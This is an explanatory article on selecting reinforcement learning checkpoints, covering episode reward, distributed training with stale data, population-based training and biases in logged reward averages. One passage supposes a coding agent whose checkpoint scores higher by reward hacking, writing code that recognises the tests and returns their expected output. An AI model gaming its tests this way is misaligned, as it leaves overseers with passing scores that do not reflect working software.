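# Choosing a checkpoint for a reinforcement learning agent, and how far to trust episode reward

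## What is being chosen, and what episode reward measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot's surroundings or a computer terminal, and receives numbers, called rewards, that depend on what happens. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward and produces many successive versions of it, so somebody has to choose which one to keep. People usually keep the version with the highest total reward per attempt. How far to trust that choice depends on what the total measures.

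### The training loop

Training changes the policy, the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, explains that a policy in modern systems is a function with adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network. Some policies always take the same action in the same situation, while others assign a probability to each possible action and draw one at random according to those probabilities.

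*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) presents the training loop as a short algorithm. It starts from a randomly initialised policy. The current policy acts for a fixed number of steps while the program stores the situations, actions and rewards. The program uses these records to estimate how to change the parameters to increase reward, then updates them. The new policy joins the list of earlier ones, and the loop repeats until the budget of steps runs out. The algorithm then returns one policy from the list, but does not specify how to choose it.

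A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy at one moment of training. A run usually passes through far more policies than anyone saves, so a policy that was good for only a few updates between two saves is lost. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, a 2026 paper, compared only six candidates: the starting model and the saves after 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 iterations. The save at 100 did best, and the final evaluation used it instead of the last one.

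### Adding up an episode

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. Its episode reward, also called the return, is the sum of the rewards the agent receives during that attempt. For example, if an agent in a small maze picks up a coin (reward 2), crosses an empty room (reward 0) and reaches the exit (reward 10), the episode reward is 2 + 0 + 10 = 12.

Many algorithms use a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay:

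R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 the same episode is worth 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1. Discounting can change how episodes rank. A second episode with rewards of 6, 5 and 0 has a plain sum of 11, which is lower than the first episode's 12, but a discounted sum of 10.5, which is higher than the first episode's 10.1.

OpenAI gives two reasons for discounting: a reward now is worth more than a reward later, and an infinite sum of rewards may not converge without it. Discounting can also make the return depend on how quickly the agent succeeds. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in a maze that pays 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. Near the end of training, the agent needed 15 to 17 steps to reach the goal, and its discounted return stayed between 0.86 and 0.84. Without discounting, every successful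 episode would have scored 1, regardless of length.

In that maze the discount is part of the task. Often, though, the task has no discount, and the programmer adds one to the learning algorithm because it makes training work better. Patterson and colleagues advise treating such a discount as an internal setting of the agent and measuring performance by the undiscounted return. This is the sensible default for comparing checkpoints, since people who use the finished agent don't care about a training aid.

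One episode is not enough to judge a policy, because the environment is random and often the policy is too. A policy's performance is its expected episode reward, J(π) = E[R], where π is the policy and the average is over all the episodes it might produce. If the maze agent reaches the exit in three episodes out of four and otherwise gets only the coin, its performance is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 2 = 9.5, although each episode scores either 12 or 2. In most practical tasks nobody can compute this expectation exactly, so people estimate it with the mean reward over a number of episodes.

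The mean also leaves out a lot of information. A policy that scored 9.5 every time would have the same mean reward as the one that fails a quarter of the time. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) point out in *Moments Matter* that agents often reach the same return with very different behaviour, and that for simulated walking robots the difference can be between a steady gait and an unstable one.

### Episodes in games, robots and language models

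For a game agent, an episode is one game and the rewards come from the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an early demonstration that a neural network could learn to play video games this way, measured its agents by their average total reward per game.

Simulated robots usually earn a small reward at every step for moving well. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In the walker2d task, a fall ends the episode early and the robot earns nothing more. In halfcheetah, the episode continues after a mishap, but the robot may get stuck in a position where it collects almost no reward. A low total in either task therefore often comes from one mishap in an otherwise competent run. Other robot work counts successes and ignores the quality of movement. *RACE* (2026), a method for choosing among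 robot checkpoints, defines a checkpoint's quality as the probability that the robot reaches a successful state before time runs out.

A language model's episode can be a single answer, which a checker compares with the known solution. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) describes an exact-match reward, which is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Episodes are longer when the model uses tools. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the model emits an action, such as a block of code, and the environment returns the output. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a turn limit. Tests then check the state of the environment and give a reward of 1 or 0, regardless of the steps the model took. With binary rewards like these, the mean episode reward is the fraction of attempts that succeeded.

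Many tasks, such as writing a clear essay, have no such checker. For these, the reward can come from a reward model, a second neural network trained to score the agent's output. Reward models can also be used where tests exist. For example, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a rubric-based reward model to train software-engineering agents. The curve of mean episode reward looks much the same whether the scores come from a maths checker or a reward model, but a reward model's scores are predictions of quality and can be wrong.

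### Why performance rises and falls

The newest checkpoint is not always the best, so one has to be chosen. Performance climbs and drops during training, often recovers, and sometimes collapses. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a language-model run that improved until about step 280 and then declined, leaving a last checkpoint far worse than an earlier one. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on separate competition maths problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067.

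Much of the trouble arises because the policy generates its own training data. In ordinary supervised learning the data set is fixed, but here each update changes how the agent acts, which changes the situations it meets and therefore the data for the next update. Each update is also a guess, because the program estimates the right direction from a limited batch of episodes, some of which were lucky. Many algorithms also learn to predict future reward and correct each prediction using their own later predictions, a technique called bootstrapping. Echevarrieta and colleagues note that this lets errors spread from one estimate to the next. Designers also make the agent act somewhat at random during training so that it tries things it would otherwise skip.

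Neural networks bring a further difficulty, because the same weights determine behaviour in every situation. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) examines how training on a small batch of situations also changes the network's output for situations outside it. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) that within a few updates, a typical agent for Atari games changes its preferred action in a large fraction of situations.

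Most of those changes may do no harm, but occasionally one does a lot. Rahn and colleagues took 600 policies from the training runs of three popular algorithms, gave each policy 1,000 alternative single updates, and ran every resulting policy in the simulator. For many of the policies, some updates cut the return to less than half its typical value. In the worst cases, roughly one update in ten did so. They also compared a good and a bad outcome from the same starting policy, and the two simulated walkers moved almost identically until one made a misstep and fell. Both the policies and the simulator's physics were deterministic, so randomness in the environment cannot explain the falls. They advise against simply deploying whatever policy the run ends with. The one-in-ten figure comes from simulated robots, and there is no reason to expect the same number for a language model.

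In reinforcement learning for language models, one program generates the answers and another computes the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same words even with identical weights. The generating program may also be running on old weights. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two sources of error and finds a feedback loop in the second, in which the lag biases an update and the biased update enlarges the next lag. In the run that declined after step 280, the numerical differences alone caused the decline. When both programs' arithmetic was matched exactly and everything else was kept the same, training reward kept rising to 0.753. The reward curve by itself would not have revealed the cause, since badly tuned settings or a badly specified reward can also make a run collapse.

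### Why episode reward is the default

Episode reward is the obvious measure for ranking checkpoints, since training is designed to maximise its expected value. It also requires no extra measurement. The sample code in OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same introduction, adds up the rewards when each episode ends, uses the total to weight the next update, and saves it in a list for the log. The mean of that list gives a single number for sorting checkpoints.

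Every training program also prints the loss, the quantity that the update step is meant to reduce. People who come from supervised learning are used to watching it, but OpenAI warns that in this family of methods "the loss function means nothing" and that a policy can get much worse while its loss improves.

A more serious alternative to episode reward is the network's own prediction of future reward. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* tracked this prediction on a fixed set of game situations because its plots of average reward were so noisy that learning hardly seemed to progress. The predictions gave a much smoother curve, but that curve is only as reliable as the predictions, and an overconfident network would produce one that looked just as reassuring. Episode reward at least measures what the agent actually collected.

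### Three questions behind one number

Suppose checkpoint 400 of a coding agent passes the tests in 65 percent of its episodes and checkpoint 500 in 62 percent. The claim that checkpoint 400 is better can mean at least three things, and the two percentages are much stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

It can mean that checkpoint 400 has the higher expected episode reward on these tasks. This is a statistical question, because the three-point difference may be luck, and running more episodes will eventually show whether it is.

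It can also mean that checkpoint 400 writes better software. That is a claim about the true reward, a measure of what the designers want, which is often expensive or unavailable. The program instead computes and optimises a proxy reward, which here is passing the tests. Suppose checkpoint 400 earned its extra three points by reward hacking, writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected output. Ten thousand more episodes would then only confirm its lead, because more data makes the estimate of the proxy more precise without bringing the proxy closer to the goal.

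Finally, it can mean that checkpoint 400 will do better on the tasks users give it. Expected episode reward is an average over a particular set of tasks and starting situations. Echevarrieta and colleagues include the environment in their formula for performance and then omit it for brevity, which is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. New tasks change what is being averaged, so the ranking of checkpoints may change too.

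*Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, picks the checkpoint with the highest success rate on one set of tasks and reports results on a separate public benchmark, Terminal-Bench. This guards against choosing a checkpoint because it happens to suit the benchmark, but it doesn't help if the tests for both the selection tasks and the benchmark reward the wrong thing.

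## How training is spread across machines

Training a policy involves two jobs, playing episodes and computing updates, and playing often takes most of the machines. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) note in *IMPALA* that the leading agents of the time could need a billion game frames and several days to master a single domain. Engineers therefore run many copies of the environment at once. Processes called workers play the episodes and send on the data, which a process called the learner uses to update the policy. The main layouts differ in what the workers send and which processes have to wait. The choice of layout also affects the checkpoints, because it determines how old the data behind each update is, and old data can slow or destabilise learning.

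### Synchronous collection

In the simplest layout, all workers start with the same policy, play their share of the episodes and stop. The learner waits for the last worker to finish, updates the policy and sends out the new weights, and the workers start again. The survey *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Samsami and Alimadad, 2020) describes a well-known algorithm of this kind, A2C, in which a coordinator delays the update until every worker is done.

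The main advantage of this layout is that every update uses data from the current policy, but one slow episode leaves the other machines idle. *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clemente, Martínez and Chandra, 2017) describes a version of A2C that synchronises after every action. The program chooses one action for each copy of the environment and cannot choose the next ones until the slowest copy has responded. This works well on Atari games, which run quickly, and it matched the best results of the time after a few hours of training.

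Espeholt and colleagues measured how much the waiting slows training in slower environments. With 48 CPUs, this version of A2C processed 9,000 frames a second on one task but only 5,000 on another, where episodes varied in length and took a long time to restart. Adding a GPU, a chip that speeds up the neural network, raised the speed to 13,000 on the first task and 5,500 on the second. When the workers waited for one another only after a stretch of several actions, the speed on the second task rose to 17,500 without a GPU.

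Language models make the problem worse because their answers vary so much in length. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao et al., 2025) describes models that write tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering. The paper's conference slides show a batch in which one answer takes two hours and the rest take ten minutes. A GPU that finishes in ten minutes then sits idle for 110 minutes. Adding GPUs doesn't solve this, because a synchronous system spreads generation over all of them. Each GPU then handles fewer answers at a time, and below a certain number its speed is limited by how fast it can read from memory.

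### A3C: workers that send gradients

One way to remove the waiting is to let each worker update the policy on its own schedule. Gorila, a 2015 system, did this across 130 machines. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which does it on a single computer. Its workers run in parallel on the cores of one processor and share one set of weights in memory.

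Each worker copies the shared weights and plays up to a fixed number of steps in its own copy of the environment. It then computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change for every weight, and applies it to the shared weights itself, without a separate learner. The worker then starts over without waiting for the others.

"Actor-critic" refers to two outputs of the network. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the prediction of future reward, also called the value function and written V. The gradient makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse.

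Running in parallel also makes training more stable. Successive moments of one game resemble each other, and a network that trains on them in order can become unstable. Earlier agents avoided this with a replay memory, which stores past steps and returns them in random order. In A3C, the workers are in different parts of the game, so their combined data is already mixed. A3C beat the best earlier Atari results in half the training time, on an ordinary multi-core processor instead of a GPU. The paper's learning curves somewhat exaggerate its advantage, though, because they average the best 5 of 50 runs with different learning rates, while the curves for the older agent average 5 runs at one fixed setting.

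A3C has two weaknesses when training is spread across many machines. While one worker plays, the others keep changing the shared weights, so its gradient is slightly out of date when it arrives, and A3C doesn't correct for this. Sending gradients over a network also uses a lot of bandwidth, since each contains one number for every weight.

### IMPALA: workers that send trajectories

IMPALA brings back the separate learner, but the workers keep playing instead of waiting for it. Each worker fetches the latest policy, plays a fixed number of steps and puts a record of them, called a trajectory, in a queue. The trajectory contains the situations, actions and rewards, along with the probability the worker's policy assigned to each action. The learner takes batches of trajectories from the queue and computes all the gradients on a GPU, which handles a few large jobs much better than many small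 ones.

With 500 CPUs, one GPU and a small network with two convolutional layers, IMPALA processed 250,000 frames a second, or about 21 billion a day. Each action covers four frames, so the agents made about 62,500 decisions a second. A3C processed 46,000 to 50,000 frames a second with 200 CPUs. With a 15-layer network, IMPALA processed 30,000 frames a second with one GPU for learning and 210,000 with eight. Time to reach a given score is a more useful comparison than frames per second. On a set of 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach a level that A3C approached after seven and a half days.

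Both systems are now outdated. Samsami and Alimadad had already listed as a drawback that IMPALA's workers run the policy on CPUs. This is tolerable for a network with about a million weights, but a language model with billions of weights needs GPUs just to play an episode. Newer systems still use the queue, the independent learner and the correction for old data.

### Staleness and its correction

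Because IMPALA's workers keep playing while the learner updates, a trajectory may come from a policy several updates older than the learner's current one. This lag, counted in updates, is the staleness of the data. The lag also means that the training reward in the log averages over several versions of the policy.

Stale data over-represents the actions that the worker's older policy favored. If an action had probability 0.2 under that policy and has probability 0.5 under the learner's, its outcome should be weighted by 2.5, because the learner's policy would choose it 2.5 times as often. This reweighting is called importance sampling. The weight is the importance ratio π/μ, where π is the action's probability under the learner's policy and μ is its probability under the worker's.

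The trouble is that the outcome of a stretch of play depends on all its actions, so an exact correction multiplies their ratios. Ten actions with a ratio of 2.5 each would give a weight above 9,500, and one trajectory could swamp a whole batch. V-trace, IMPALA's correction, therefore clips the ratios. For each situation xₛ it computes a target vₛ, and the learner moves its prediction V(xₛ) towards that target:

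vₛ = V(xₛ) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻ˢ (cₛ cₛ₊₁ … cₜ₋₁) δₜ, with t running from s to s + n − 1

δₜ = ρₜ (rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ))

ρₜ = min(ρ̄, πₜ/μₜ) and cₜ = min(c̄, πₜ/μₜ)

The bracket in the second line is the surprise at step t, which is the reward plus the next prediction, minus the current prediction. The cap ρ̄ limits how much each surprise counts, and the cap c̄ limits how strongly later surprises affect earlier predictions. Espeholt and colleagues set both caps to 1, after trying 1, 10 and 100 for ρ̄.

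With a cap of 1, the ratio of 2.5 becomes 1. If the prediction was 5 before the action and 6 afterwards, the reward was 1, and γ is 0.9, then the surprise is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. The one-step target is 5 + 1.4 = 6.4, while the unclipped ratio would have given 5 + 2.5 × 1.4 = 8.5. Ratios below 1 stay as they are. If the action's probability had instead dropped from 0.5 to 0.2, its ratio would be 0.4 and the target 5.56. Every later surprise in the trajectory would also be multiplied by at most 0.4 before being added to this target, so V-trace gives little weight to what followed an action that the current policy has mostly stopped taking. When the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary target for n steps of play.

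With clipping at ρ̄, the predictions no longer exactly describe the learner's policy, but one between the worker's and the learner's, whose probabilities are proportional to the smaller of ρ̄μ and π. If the agent in the example has just one other action, the worker's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 and the learner's are both 0.5. The smaller values are 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.7, so the predictions describe a policy that takes the first action 0.2/0.7, or 29 percent, of the time. The cap c̄ changes only how fast the predictions settle.

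Espeholt and colleagues tested whether the correction matters by training agents with and without it on five tasks and averaging the three best settings for each method. On a laser-tag task, the mean final return was 5.0 without correction and 31.3 with V-trace. The difference was much smaller on a maze task, 40.3 without correction and 46.8 with V-trace. A simpler method, which reweights each policy update by its own ratio and leaves the value targets unchanged, did about as well as V-trace at this low staleness.

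They then made the data staler by drawing half of every batch from a memory of old trajectories. The return fell on all five tasks without correction but rose slightly on all five with V-trace, which beat every other method on four of them. Moderately stale data is therefore usable if the algorithm accounts for its age.

### Language models: new weights in the middle of an answer

AReaL applies the same layout to language models, with separate groups of GPUs for generating answers and for computing updates. Each finished answer goes to a reward service for scoring and then into a buffer. As soon as the buffer holds a full batch, the learner takes it, updates the weights and publishes them. The learner uses each answer only once.

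AReaL's workers stop in mid-answer to load new weights, because a worker that finished a long answer first could stay on the old weights for many updates. They then redo the stored calculations for the text so far and continue with the next token. One answer can therefore contain text from several versions of the model. Fu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to sampling the whole answer from a single policy, so importance ratios remain valid as long as the program uses the probability each token had when it was generated.

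AReaL also limits how far the workers may run ahead. A worker may start a new answer only if

⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η

where N is the number of answers so far including the new one, B the batch size, i the number of updates so far and η the permitted staleness. The half-brackets mean rounding down. With batches of 100, ten completed updates and η = 4, N can go up to 1,500. The learner has used 1,000 of those, so at most 500 answers can be in progress or waiting. With η = 0 the allowance shrinks to 100, a single batch, and training is synchronous again. Fu and colleagues used η = 4 for coding and η = 8 for maths.

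To handle the remaining staleness, AReaL modifies PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that limits large changes to the policy. Once an update has raised the probability of a good token by more than a set fraction, for example 20 percent, PPO stops increasing it. PPO measures that rise relative to the policy that generated the data, so if that policy is old, the limit keeps the learner close to an outdated model. AReaL instead measures the rise relative to the learner's policy just before the update, and corrects for the age of the data with a separate ratio.

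Suppose a good token had probability 0.2 when the worker generated it, 0.4 just before the update and 0.44 partway through the update. Standard PPO divides 0.44 by 0.2, gets a ratio of 2.2 and stops raising the token's probability. AReaL divides 0.44 by 0.4, gets 1.1 and keeps raising it. AReaL also multiplies the token's contribution to the update by 0.4/0.2 = 2, to correct for the token having been generated by an older policy.

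Fu and colleagues report that AReaL trains up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs, with equal or better final accuracy. They tested it on maths and coding with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The 2.77 figure is a best case from the system's own developers. But they trained for a fixed number of updates and evaluated the last checkpoint, so they did not get the accuracy result by picking a lucky peak mid-run.

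Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system for a model with 250 billion parameters. The system also loads new weights partway through an answer, but it controls staleness token by token. A token counts as fresh if its staleness is below a set maximum. The learner trains on an answer if a large enough share of its tokens is fresh, but it skips the stale tokens. If the required share were 70 percent, for example, an answer with 8,000 fresh tokens out of 10,000 would qualify, and the learner would skip the 2,000 stale ones at the beginning. Discarding the whole answer would waste the computation used to generate it.

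At the start of asynchronous training, short answers finish first, so the first batches would consist mostly of short answers and the model could learn a false connection between length and reward. To prevent this, Upstage generates several batches' worth of answers before the first update, then fills every batch from the whole range of lengths. It also discards episodes that failed because a container crashed or a file system broke, since the policy did not cause those low rewards. Upstage drops tokens with extreme importance ratios from the update, whereas V-trace would clip the ratios. Upstage gives no measurements of speed or stability for these choices, so how much each one helps is unknown.

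### Where staleness builds up

A tighter limit on staleness keeps the data fresher but brings back some of the waiting. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, look for a better trade-off by splitting staleness into two parts. Generation staleness builds up while the model writes an answer, and waiting staleness while the finished answer sits in the buffer. Suppose version 10 of the policy writes the first half of an answer's tokens, version 12 writes the rest, and the learner uses the answer at version 17. The tokens lag by 7 and 5 updates, or 6 on average, of which 1 is generation staleness and 5 are waiting staleness.

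They first trained an eight-billion-parameter model several times, varying the limit on how stale an answer could be and still be used for training. Higher limits slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of eight updates. They then tracked the buffer during a run and found that a backlog formed whenever workers produced answers faster than the learner used them. The backlog did not speed up training, because the learner was already fully occupied, but each update made every answer in it one update staler.

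The PACE method discards the surplus. If the buffer holds 150 answers and the target is 100, the rejection rate moves towards 50/150, or one third. Simply discarding the stalest answers would make training drift towards easy questions, because hard questions tend to need long answers, which collect more generation staleness. PACE therefore counts waiting staleness in full but discounts generation staleness if the updated model still assigns similar probabilities to the text written so far.

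On six GPUs, one update took 97.0 seconds with synchronous training, 26.2 seconds with plain asynchronous training and 28.2 seconds with PACE. The table shows the highest average accuracy, in percent, across six sets of competition maths problems at any single evaluation in the first 300 updates. The models in the right-hand column could run code while solving the problems.

| Training method | Single answer | With code execution |
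|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.07 | 45.06 |
| Asynchronous, no filtering | 36.34 | 29.24 |
| PACE, ranking answers by generation staleness only | 36.15 | 44.18 |
| PACE, ranking answers by total staleness | 39.20 | 45.82 |
| PACE, full version | 41.29 | 47.91 |

Plain asynchronous training was 3.7 times as fast per update as synchronous training but lost almost 5 points in one setting and 16 in the other. PACE recovered the lost points and kept nearly all the speed. Its lead of 0.22 points over synchronous training in the first column could easily be due to chance. All the scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues picked the best evaluation on the same problems that supply the score. The kind of staleness that matters also differs between the two settings. When the ranking ignored waiting staleness, the entire gain disappeared for single answers, but most of it remained with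 code execution.

Checkpoints from runs organised differently are best compared by hours as well as updates. At the speeds above, 300 updates take about eight hours synchronously and a little over two hours asynchronously, so checkpoints with the same number of updates can differ widely in training time as well as in quality.

### Population-based training

All the layouts so far train one policy. Researchers usually need many runs, because the outcome depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) run many learners side by side and let the weak ones copy the strong ones. In their reinforcement learning experiments, each member of the population was a complete A3C-style agent with its own workers. Members share only their scores, weights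 and hyperparameters, and they never wait for one another.

Every member repeats the following steps:

1. Train with the current hyperparameters.
2. Measure performance, in these experiments by the rewards of the last 10 training episodes.
3. After 1 to 10 million steps since the last comparison, compare with other members. If the copying rule calls for it, take over the weights and hyperparameters of a better member.
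4. After copying, change the hyperparameters at random, either by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2 or by drawing new values.

Population-based training repeatedly selects among policies during training and discards the weights of those not selected. At the end, it returns the member of the population with the highest score.

A toy problem shows why copying helps. The score to maximise is 1.2 − (a² + b²), and two learners both start at a = b = 0.9. One can reduce only a and the other only b, so each alone gets stuck at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one every few steps and then makes a small random change to its direction, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement in this example came from the copying, and the random changes added a little.

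Jaderberg and colleagues tried two copying rules for reinforcement learning. Under the first, a member picks another at random and compares the last 10 episode rewards of each with Welch's t-test, which relates the difference between two means to the noise in them:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the means and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how much the rewards vary. The member copies the other if the other has a higher mean and the difference passes the test. Suppose the standard deviations are 30 and 20. A lead of 15 points gives t = 1.3, and a lead of 30 gives t = 2.6. The usual 5 percent threshold is about 2.1 in this case, so the member would copy the other only if it led by 30 points.

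The second rule ranks the whole population by episode reward. Any member in the bottom 20 percent copies a random member of the top 20 percent, so in a population of 40, the lowest eight copy from the highest eight. The rule has no check for noise, and with ten episodes it can easily rank two similar agents in the wrong order. A wrong copy does less harm here than a wrong final choice of checkpoint, because training continues and later comparisons can correct the mistake.

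Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with random search, which trains the same number of learners with random hyperparameters and no copying. On tasks in a simulated 3D world, the best agent's average score was 93 percent of human performance with random search and 106 percent with the method. The score rose from 147 to 181 percent on four Atari games and from 36 to 39 percent on small StarCraft II tasks. The comparison is reasonably fair because both scores are for the best agent in equally large populations. Copying weights alone or tuning hyperparameters alone helped less than doing both. Espeholt and colleagues also trained IMPALA in a population of 24, which raised its score on the 30 tasks from 46.5 to 49.4 percent of human performance.

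The measure in step 2 can differ from the quantity that the updates optimise. In a machine translation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues selected members by translation quality on one set of texts. Population-based training beat a carefully tuned baseline by 0.52 points on that set and by 0.35 on a separate set. The smaller gain on the second set would be expected if part of the first gain came from selecting on the first set, though one pair of numbers proves little.

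The method is also greedy, because it favours the members that are ahead now. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of 10 or fewer gave more erratic and sometimes worse results, since the members soon became too similar, and that 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains. But a larger population is still greedy. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) uses the learning rate to explain the problem. Lowering it often improves performance immediately, but good schedules keep it high for much of the training. A member that lowers it early scores higher in the next comparison, the others copy it, and the whole population ends up making small updates too soon. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, the schedules that population-based training found led to 71.7 percent accuracy, against 76.6 percent for a hand-tuned schedule. The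 checkpoint that performs best now can therefore be a poor one to continue training from.

Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. The first group competes on current performance, as before. The second competes on how well its weights respond to further training. To measure this, extra learners called evaluators copy the weights of a member of the second group and train them with the best hyperparameters from the first. The program then compares the evaluators' learning curves from a point of equal performance and prefers the one that climbs higher over the same number of steps. If an evaluator improves significantly faster than the leading member of the first group, that member copies the evaluator's weights. The second group can therefore keep a high learning rate without being selected against, and the first group lowers the rate later.

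On ImageNet this raised accuracy to 76.5 percent, nearly equal to that of the hand-tuned schedule. Dalibard and Jaderberg also report faster learning and higher final performance than ordinary population-based training on a selection of reinforcement learning tasks. The method needs extra computation because it runs three evaluators for every four members whose potential they measure. For reinforcement learning, they used groups of 18 instead of 8 because training is noisier. The method assumes that, of two networks with similar performance and hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better. This is plausible for image classification, where learning is stable, but riskier in reinforcement learning, where a policy can improve quickly and then collapse.

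## Reading the episode reward that many workers report

Population-based training ranks agents by the rewards of their last few training episodes. The reward displayed during ordinary training is computed similarly. When a worker finishes an episode, it sends the total reward to the main program. The program keeps the most recent totals, called the window, and displays their mean. When the program saves a checkpoint, the log shows that mean beside the checkpoint, although earlier policies may have earned most of the rewards.

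Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, reports the mean reward over the last 100 finished training episodes by default. Its *Logger* page includes a sample printout in which 19 rounds of training have used 77,824 steps. Episodes last 200 steps, so each round yields about 20 of them and the 100-episode window covers about five successive policies. The mean reward in the printout is −227 for the training episodes and −157 for separate evaluation episodes. The gap of 70 points could come from the older policies in the window, from exploration during training or from luck, and the printout doesn't contain enough information to separate these causes.

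### The average lags behind the policy

Suppose a policy that earned 200 per episode collapses and now earns 50. After 20 new episodes, a 100-episode window still holds 80 old ones, so the reported average is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170. A checkpoint saved then looks more than three times as good as it is. When a policy improves, the reported average is too low. If reward jumps from 50 to 200, the average after 20 new episodes is 80.

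The lag also makes the displayed reward peak after the policy has got worse. Suppose a policy earns 100 for a long time, then 200 for 60 episodes, then 150. When the reward drops to 150, the 100-episode window holds 60 episodes at 200 and 40 at 100, so the mean is 160. Each new 150 then replaces an old 100, and the mean keeps rising for another 40 episodes until it peaks at 180. Anyone who saves a checkpoint at that peak gets the policy that earns 150. The policy that earned 200 is lost unless an earlier checkpoint contains it.

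How far back a window reaches depends on how many episodes finish between updates. The forum post *Unable to replicate original PPO performance* lists settings for training PPO on Atari games that run eight copies of the game for 128 steps each between updates. If a game lasts 1,000 steps, about one game finishes per update, and a window of 100 games reaches back almost 100 updates. Each game also spans about eight updates, so its reward doesn't measure the performance of any single checkpoint.

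A language-model batch may contain hundreds of answers, so a 100-episode window can fit inside one update. Even then, the window may include stale answers from several earlier policies.

Shortening the window reduces the lag but makes the figure noisier. In RLlib, the reinforcement learning library of the Ray project, a window of 1 turns smoothing off and reports only the latest episode. According to Ray's documentation, if a training iteration yields more episodes than the window holds, all of them count. But a user who quotes the logging code in *Change the episode metrics as the timeframe is a bit vague?* says that it keeps only the most recent episodes that fit in the window, so it is worth checking how the installed version behaves. The same user fed the logger ten episodes with rewards from 0 to 9 and then five with rewards from 100 to 140. With a window of 10, the mean was 63.5, although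 every new episode had earned at least 100.

A flat curve can also mean that there is no new data. RLlib's mean does not change if no episode finishes during a round of play, as a reply in the forum thread *Constant episode_reward_mean over training, even setting horizon parameter* explains.

The remedy is to freeze a checkpoint and run new episodes with it. Even then, the score can be reported with the wrong checkpoint. RLlib can evaluate one policy while it trains the next, which saves time but delays the results by one iteration. According to Ray's documentation, a good score reported at iteration 42 belongs to the weights from iteration 41, so the user should probably pick checkpoint 41. RLlib can also reset every environment before an evaluation, which excludes episodes begun with earlier weights.

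### Short episodes finish first

Suppose half of a policy's episodes last 10 steps and earn a reward of 10, while the other half last 100 steps and earn 100. The true mean reward is 55. If 100 workers start together and the program stops counting at 50 finished episodes, it counts almost only short ones and reports about 10. Repeating the evaluation would give the same wrong answer because the error comes from the stopping rule.

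If the workers kept playing with the same policy, the bias would fade, because each worker would finish short and long episodes in their true proportions. The bias is therefore greatest just after all the environments start together, at the beginning of a run and at every evaluation that resets them. Limiting the evaluation's total time causes the same bias as limiting the number of episodes. For example, if the evaluation above ran for 50 steps, no long episode would finish.

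*Evaluation*, a guide for agents trained on a changing set of tasks, warns against saving the first 10 results from parallel environments because the shorter episodes likely earned less. That holds in games that reward survival, but in other tasks shorter episodes can earn more. In *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to operate websites, failed attempts averaged 12.5 steps at the start of training and successful ones 5.1. Counting only the first episodes to finish there would make the agent look better than it is.

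Stable-Baselines3 prevents the bias by giving each environment a fixed quota. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* page describes the division, and the rule itself is in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.evaluation*. For N episodes and n environments, numbered from i = 0 to n − 1, the quota of environment i is

⌊(N + i)/n⌋

With 10 episodes and 4 environments, the quotas are 2, 2, 3 and 3. The evaluation continues until every environment has filled its quota, and the program ignores any extra episodes from the fast ones. In the example with 100 workers, an evaluation of 100 episodes would take one from each worker. About half would be long, so the mean would be close to 55. However, the program has to wait for the slowest environment.

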